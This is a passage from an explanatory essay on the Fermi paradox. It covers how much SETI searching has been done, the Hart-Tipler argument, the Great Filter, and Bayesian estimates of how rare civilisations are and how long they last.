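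The survey conflicts with the pessimists less than it seems to, because it counted the people who thought life likely and did not measure how likely they thought it was. Sandberg and colleagues' distributions give a chance of about two in three that the observable universe has other life, and 62 per cent that it has other civilisations. Someone who accepted those figures could agree with all three statements.

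The phrase "somewhere in the universe" also makes the statements easy to accept. Even if N were one in a million, there would be about 67,000 civilisations in the observable universe, but humans would almost certainly be alone in the Galaxy.

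## What the absence of detected civilisations shows

Nobody has detected another civilisation, and the distributions for N in the last section do not account for this. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle in 1950, when he asked colleagues at Los Alamos "Where are they?". However, *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) traces the idea to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, decades earlier.

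The Fermi observation includes both the lack of detected signals and the apparent lack of alien settlement in the Solar System. The lack of settlement is much stronger evidence, because the Galaxy is old enough for a single expanding civilisation to have reached every star many times over. The lack of signals is weaker evidence because astronomers have examined only a tiny share of the places, times and frequencies where a signal could be.

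### What the searches have covered

Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, described a radio signal by eight quantities: its direction (which takes two), distance, strength, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and how often it repeats. They set limits on each, such as a distance of up to 33,000 light years and at least one repetition a year, and calculated that past searches had covered about six parts in a billion billion of this eight-dimensional space. This is equivalent to searching 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans, roughly the volume of a large hot tub.

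The astronomer Jill Tarter and her colleagues made a similar estimate in 2010. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), their estimate was equivalent to between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres of the oceans' water, depending on how long transmitters last.

These fractions don't give the chance that a search would have succeeded. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the measure used by Wright and colleagues gives every part of the search space equal weight, even where a signal is unlikely, and that high frequencies make up most of the total.

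An upper limit on the share of stars with a transmitter is easier to interpret. If a search of n stars finds nothing, that share is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) reports on 70,857 stars observed with the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope. All of the roughly 100 million candidate signals came from human technology. Fewer than 63 in a million stars within 20,000 light years therefore have a transmitter that the search could detect. Such a transmitter would have to point at Earth all the time, concentrate its power in a narrow band of frequencies, and be about 2,300 times as bright as the radar at the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico.

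Most modern human transmitters spread their power over a wide band, which searches like Margot's would miss. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for wideband signals in a general survey of the radio sky. Fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 of the broadly Sun-like stars in the sample have a steady transmitter stronger than a billion watts per hertz. Earth's combined radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, so the survey would have missed a civilisation with a million times our leakage.

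Other large radio searches have also found nothing:

- Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year programme with a budget of $100 million, has made about 1.2 million usable observations with the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa since 2022. Its best-known candidate seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. MacMahon and Czech (2026), in *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, explain that the team found similar signals when the telescope was pointing elsewhere and concluded that the source was human.
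- SETI@home used several hundred thousand volunteers' home computers to analyse 14 years of data from Arecibo. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, reduced 12 billion brief detections to about 200 candidates worth a second look. They note that no search has yet made a repeatable detection.
- Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, pointed a telescope directly away from the Sun, where any observers would see Earth cross the Sun's face and might choose that moment to signal. Three nights of pilot observations found nothing.

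Ordinary radio surveys may matter more than any of these. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) estimates that, within about 650 light years, these surveys have covered more of the relevant positions and wavelengths than all dedicated searches combined. It adds that they still cover too few frequencies to set a numerical limit.

Optical searches look for lasers. Breakthrough Listen has examined the spectra of nearby stars for laser light and used a gamma-ray observatory to look for brief flashes. A powerful laser pulse sent through a ten-metre mirror would be detectable from about 200 light years away.

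Infrared searches look for waste heat, which any civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must give off. A survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Wright and colleagues call this a necessary first step but a weak limit, because 85 per cent is close to the most that any civilisation could use.

### What a silent sky rules out

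If the Galaxy has 100 billion stars and the stars in Margot's sample are typical, about six million civilisations could have powerful transmitters pointed at Earth and the search would still have had a one in 20 chance of missing them all. If N were 10,000, Drake's usual estimate, and every civilisation had such a transmitter, the chance of finding nothing would be 99.3 per cent. Finding nothing is therefore almost as probable if N is 10,000 as if nobody else exists, so it favours an empty Galaxy by a Bayes factor of only 1.007.

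Rahvar and Rouhani take the opposite view, arguing that because light needs up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, the sky contains "a complete census of Galactic activity" over that period, which makes the lack of signals a powerful constraint. But the light arriving today from a star 50,000 light years away left 50,000 years ago. If a civilisation there transmitted only between 40,000 and 30,000 years ago, its signals have not reached us yet. Even when signals do arrive, we can detect them only if we are listening at the right frequency.

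### Hart, Tipler and the empty Solar System

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart called the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth "Fact A". *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) lists the four kinds of explanation he considered: technical (travel between stars is impossible), sociological (nobody wants to come), temporal (nobody has had time) and observational (they came and we have not noticed). He found none convincing and concluded that the Galaxy probably has no other civilisations.

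The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by considering probes that copy themselves. Rahvar and Rouhani calculated that a single ship wandering at random between stars at a tenth of the speed of light would need 100 billion years to visit a tenth of them. A self-copying probe would instead build more probes from local materials at each star it reached and send them on.

If a self-replicating probe takes 100 years to travel ten light years to the next star and another 400 to build two copies of itself, the number of probes doubles every 500 years. After 37 doublings, or 18,500 years, there would be enough for each of 100 billion stars. Only distance then limits the spread, and at ten light years every 500 years the probes would cross the Galaxy in five million years. Published estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy range from under a million years to ten billion,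 but most are around ten million, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reviews the main replies, several of which come from a 1983 paper by Carl Sagan and William Newman:

- **Civilisations leave us alone on purpose.** This would require every civilisation to follow the same policy across a Galaxy so large that messages take tens of thousands of years to cross it.
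- **Some civilisations build probes that hunt down other probes.** A 2019 study by Duncan Forgan found that such hunters would not greatly reduce the number of probes.
- **Settlement is patchy.** If some colonies never send out colonies of their own, expansion can stall and leave large empty regions, and Earth may be in one. Settlers might also pass over less pleasant worlds. Kipping thinks this matters less for machines, which have little reason to care whether a planet is pleasant.
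- **Civilisations limit their own growth.** Like the first reply, this one fails if there are even a few exceptions.

Wright and colleagues object instead that Fact A assumes visitors stay. For decades, humans have been able to reach almost anywhere on Earth within days, yet most spots on its surface show no obvious trace of people. A probe could similarly have come and gone, or could be sitting unnoticed on an asteroid, because hardly anyone has looked. Astronomers did search the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS for technological signals but found none (Mogensen, 2026, *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*).

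Given this objection, Fact A is still good evidence that nobody has permanently taken over the Solar System, but weak evidence that no small machine has ever visited.

### A limit on birth rate times lifetime

If we knew that N was at most 1, the average lifetime L could be at most 1/Γ, because N = ΓL. This limits only the product ΓL, so a short lifetime with a high birth rate fits as well as a long lifetime with a low one. Prantzos combined the Drake equation with the Fermi observation in a 2013 paper to limit the equation's factors.

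Rahvar and Rouhani's limit of 5,000 years, from a million Earth-like planets that each stay habitable for five billion years, is the case in which every planet produces a civilisation. If only a fraction f of them do, the limit rises in proportion as f falls:

| Fraction of planets that produce a civilisation (f) | One civilisation arises every | Longest average lifetime if N is at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
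| 1 | 5,000 years | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | 50,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 0.01 | 500,000 years | 500,000 years |
| One in 1,000 | 5 million years | 5 million years |
| One in a million | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |

In the last row, the limit equals the whole habitable life of a planet, so it rules nothing out. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that 5,000 years is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a forecast.

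L is limited to 5,000 years only if N is 1 or less, which the observations don't show. Even a perfect survey of the Galaxy would have a 5 per cent chance of finding nobody else if N were 3, so the limit at 95 per cent confidence would be 15,000 years. The actual radio searches are compatible with six million powerful transmitters. At one new civilisation every 5,000 years, that many would require an average lifetime of 30 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. Radio silence alone therefore puts no limit on L, even if every one of the million planets produces a civilisation.

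Their second threshold is how long civilisations would have to last to make contact. If N civilisations are spread over a disc with a radius of 30,000 light years, neighbours are about 30,000/√N light years apart. Travelling that far at a tenth of the speed of light takes 300,000/√N years, or about 200,000 years if N is 2. Rahvar and Rouhani round this to 100,000 years, which is roughly how long light takes to cross the Galaxy. They conclude that if civilisations last between 5,000 and 100,000 years, several could exist without ever finding one another.

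These two thresholds are somewhat inconsistent. If f is 1 and civilisations last 100,000 years, N is 20 rather than 2, so neighbours are closer. Lifetime then equals travel time at about 77,000 years. This is still much longer than 5,000 years, so the general conclusion holds.

Evidence about settlement limits a different product, the number of civilisations that have ever arisen multiplied by the fraction that expand. A civilisation that settled the Galaxy a billion years ago would have left traces however long it then remained detectable. Survival matters only because a civilisation has to last long enough to send out settlers.

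### The Great Filter

In his 1998 essay *The Great Filter – Are We Almost Past It?*, Robin Hanson argues that at least one of the steps towards a civilisation that spreads between the stars must be extremely improbable, because billions of planets have had the chance to produce one and, as far as anyone can tell, none has. Humans have completed every step except the last. If the improbable step is behind us, we have been lucky and may have a long future, but if it is ahead, almost every civilisation that reaches our stage fails to complete it, and we should expect to fail too.

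Bostrom argues that finding life elsewhere would be bad news, because it would raise the chance that the improbable step on the way to a detectable civilisation is still ahead of us. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this step is the origin of life, a 20 per cent chance that it is a later step humans have already taken, and a 20 per cent chance that it lies ahead. If scientists then found life on Mars that had begun independently, the origin of life could not be the improbable step. The other two possibilities would remain equally likely, so the chance that the step lies ahead would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than microbes, because they would rule out more of the steps behind us.

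This argument depends on the steps being independent, as Verendel and Häggström showed. It is also less alarming than it sounds, because the remaining step is expansion, and a civilisation can fail to expand without dying. A species that lived comfortably on its own planet for a billion years would count the same in this argument as one that destroyed itself in a century.

### Where the update falls

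Sandberg and colleagues calculated how the Fermi observation should change the estimate of each factor. They started from their prior, in which the origin of life is uncertain by some 200 powers of ten, and applied four versions of the observation one at a time. The version about galaxies assumes an even chance that taking over a galaxy's starlight is possible and, if it is, that one civilisation in 100 does it.

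| Evidence | Chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy | In the observable universe | Median f_l | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| No starlight-using civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
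| Nobody has ever settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million |

The median of f_l falls by a factor of 7 to about 10³⁷, while that of L falls by a factor of about 2 at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the Fermi observation is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humans will soon die out.

The reason is that f_l can fall much further than L. With f_l at 1, their other ranges give a median N of about 3,000. Lowering L from its median of a million years to 100 divides N by 10,000, which can just about empty the Galaxy, but L can't bring N down to one in ten billion, as f_l easily can. Once f_l is that small, the Galaxy is empty whatever L is, so we can no longer learn anything about L from the silence.

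The enormous drops in the median of f_l make the evidence look stronger than it is. Half of the prior probability for f_l lies close to 1, and the rest is spread so thinly that each power of ten just below 1 holds only about 0.8 per cent. If evidence removes a tenth of the total, nearly all of it from the half near 1, the median moves down past five percentage points of the prior probability, which span about six powers of ten. The search within 59 light years cuts the median by a factor of 200,000 but raises the chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy only from 52 to 57 per cent. Even that rise seems too large, because only a few thousand stars are that close.

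The settlement result does not change the estimate of L, partly because the calculation uses N/L, the birth rate Γ, and treats every civilisation as a potential settler however briefly it lasts. If short-lived civilisations never send out settlers, an unsettled Galaxy would also be some evidence for short lifetimes.

That result also assumes that we would recognise a settled Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues show how to allow for the chance that we would not. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the Solar System would look untouched even if others had settled the Galaxy, the probability that humans are alone in it falls from 99.6 per cent to about 90. If that chance is 50 per cent, the probability falls to about 67. The strength of the settlement evidence therefore depends mostly on how seriously one takes the objections to Hart and Tipler.

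According to Sandberg and colleagues, the update shifts to our estimate of survival if the factors before L are uncertain by less than about seven powers of ten, or if f_c is radically uncertain. The next table illustrates the first condition. It uses the ranges from the last section to show what the median of L would become if we learned that N is below 1.

| Assumption about the earlier factors | Median L before (years) | Median L after (years) |
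|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues' ranges | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Life always begins; f_i is between one in a trillion and 1, and f_c is 1 | 1 million | 60,000 |
| Life always begins; f_i is between one in 1,000 and 1, and f_c between one in 100 and 1 | 1 million | 500 |

Someone who is sure that life and intelligence arise readily should therefore find an empty Galaxy frightening. Discovering life on other planets would move everyone's estimates some way towards the bottom row, which is the numerical version of Bostrom's argument. But the range for f_i that fits the timing of evolution on Earth belongs in the middle row, where the median lifetime would still be tens of thousands of years even if the Galaxy were empty.

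### If 99 per cent destroy themselves

Many people explain the silence by supposing that civilisations destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues reply that this would have to happen almost without exception. If 99 per cent of civilisations did it, the remaining 1 per cent could still settle the Galaxy. How much that matters depends on how many have ever arisen:

| Birth rate (Γ) | Civilisations in ten billion years | Survivors if 99% destroy themselves | Share that must fail to leave fewer than one survivor |
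|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 1 billion | 10 million | 99.9999999% |
| One per 100,000 years | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.999% |
| One per ten million years | 1,000 | 10 | 99.9% |
| One per billion years | 10 | 0.1 | 90% |

Self-destruction plausibly explains the absence of detected civilisations only in the last row or two of the table, where civilisations arise so rarely that little needs explaining. At higher birth rates, nearly every civilisation would have to destroy itself, whatever its biology, politics or history. A reluctance to expand would also have to be nearly universal, and it would have to last as long as each civilisation does.

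Civilisations might also be easiest to detect while they are destroying themselves. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, notes that the brightest signal humans could produce at present would come from a global nuclear war. The volume of space in which astronomers can see a source grows as its brightness to the power 1.5. If civilisations on average spend a millionth of their time in a bright phase, those in that phase will dominate the first detections as long as they are more than 10,000 times brighter than the rest. The first civilisation that astronomers detect could therefore be a dying one, even if most last for a very long time. Similarly, giants make up fewer than 1 per cent of stars but about a third of those visible to the naked eye.

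### From the Galaxy to the universe

Tipler suggested that expanding civilisations should have filled most of the universe by now, but he did not account for the expansion of space, which slows their spread between galaxies. Kipping's 2026 paper accounts for it with a deliberately simple model. Each galaxy has the same small chance per billion years, λ, of launching a wave of colonisation. The wave spreads at a fixed speed, and no new observers arise in the galaxies it reaches. By today, waves have filled a share 1 − e^(−kλ) of the universe, where k depends on their speed and on when the first ones could have started.

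| Speed of the waves | Earliest possible start (years after the Big Bang) | Launches needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the speed of light | 7.3 billion | One per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of the speed of light | 4.5 billion | One per million galaxies |
| Nearly the speed of light | 4.5 billion | One per billion galaxies |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form, plus the time evolution took on Earth. The earlier start assumes that rocky planets formed almost at once.

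Ten times as many launches as it takes to fill half the universe would fill 99.9 per cent of it. If waves expand at a tenth of the speed of light and have the earlier start, one launch per 10¹⁷ stars fills half. If a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, that is one launch per 2 × 10¹⁶ such planets. So if one habitable planet in a million produces a civilisation, fewer than about one civilisation in 20 billion can have launched a wave, unless the universe is already more than half full.

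Observers, however, can arise only where no wave has arrived, as Kipping discusses at length. In a large enough universe, some will therefore find themselves in an untouched region even if waves have filled 99.9 per cent of it. If our existence is the only evidence, it does not help us choose between an empty universe and a nearly full one. The same selection effect weakens Hart's argument, because humans might never have arisen in a Galaxy that settlers had taken over.

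The self-indication assumption gives a different answer. If civilisations arise in proportion to λ and only in the unfilled part of the universe, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This number is largest when waves have filled 63 per cent of the universe. Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilisations gives a similar picture by different reasoning.

Astronomers could in principle check by looking for galaxies that waves have changed. The infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies is a poor test because, with one launch per million galaxies, the launch sites would be roughly 1.5 billion light years apart, and the surveyed galaxies could all lie in one untouched region. A survey reaching several billion light years would cover many launch sites, but it would find them only if the waves changed how galaxies look, which Kipping's model does not require.
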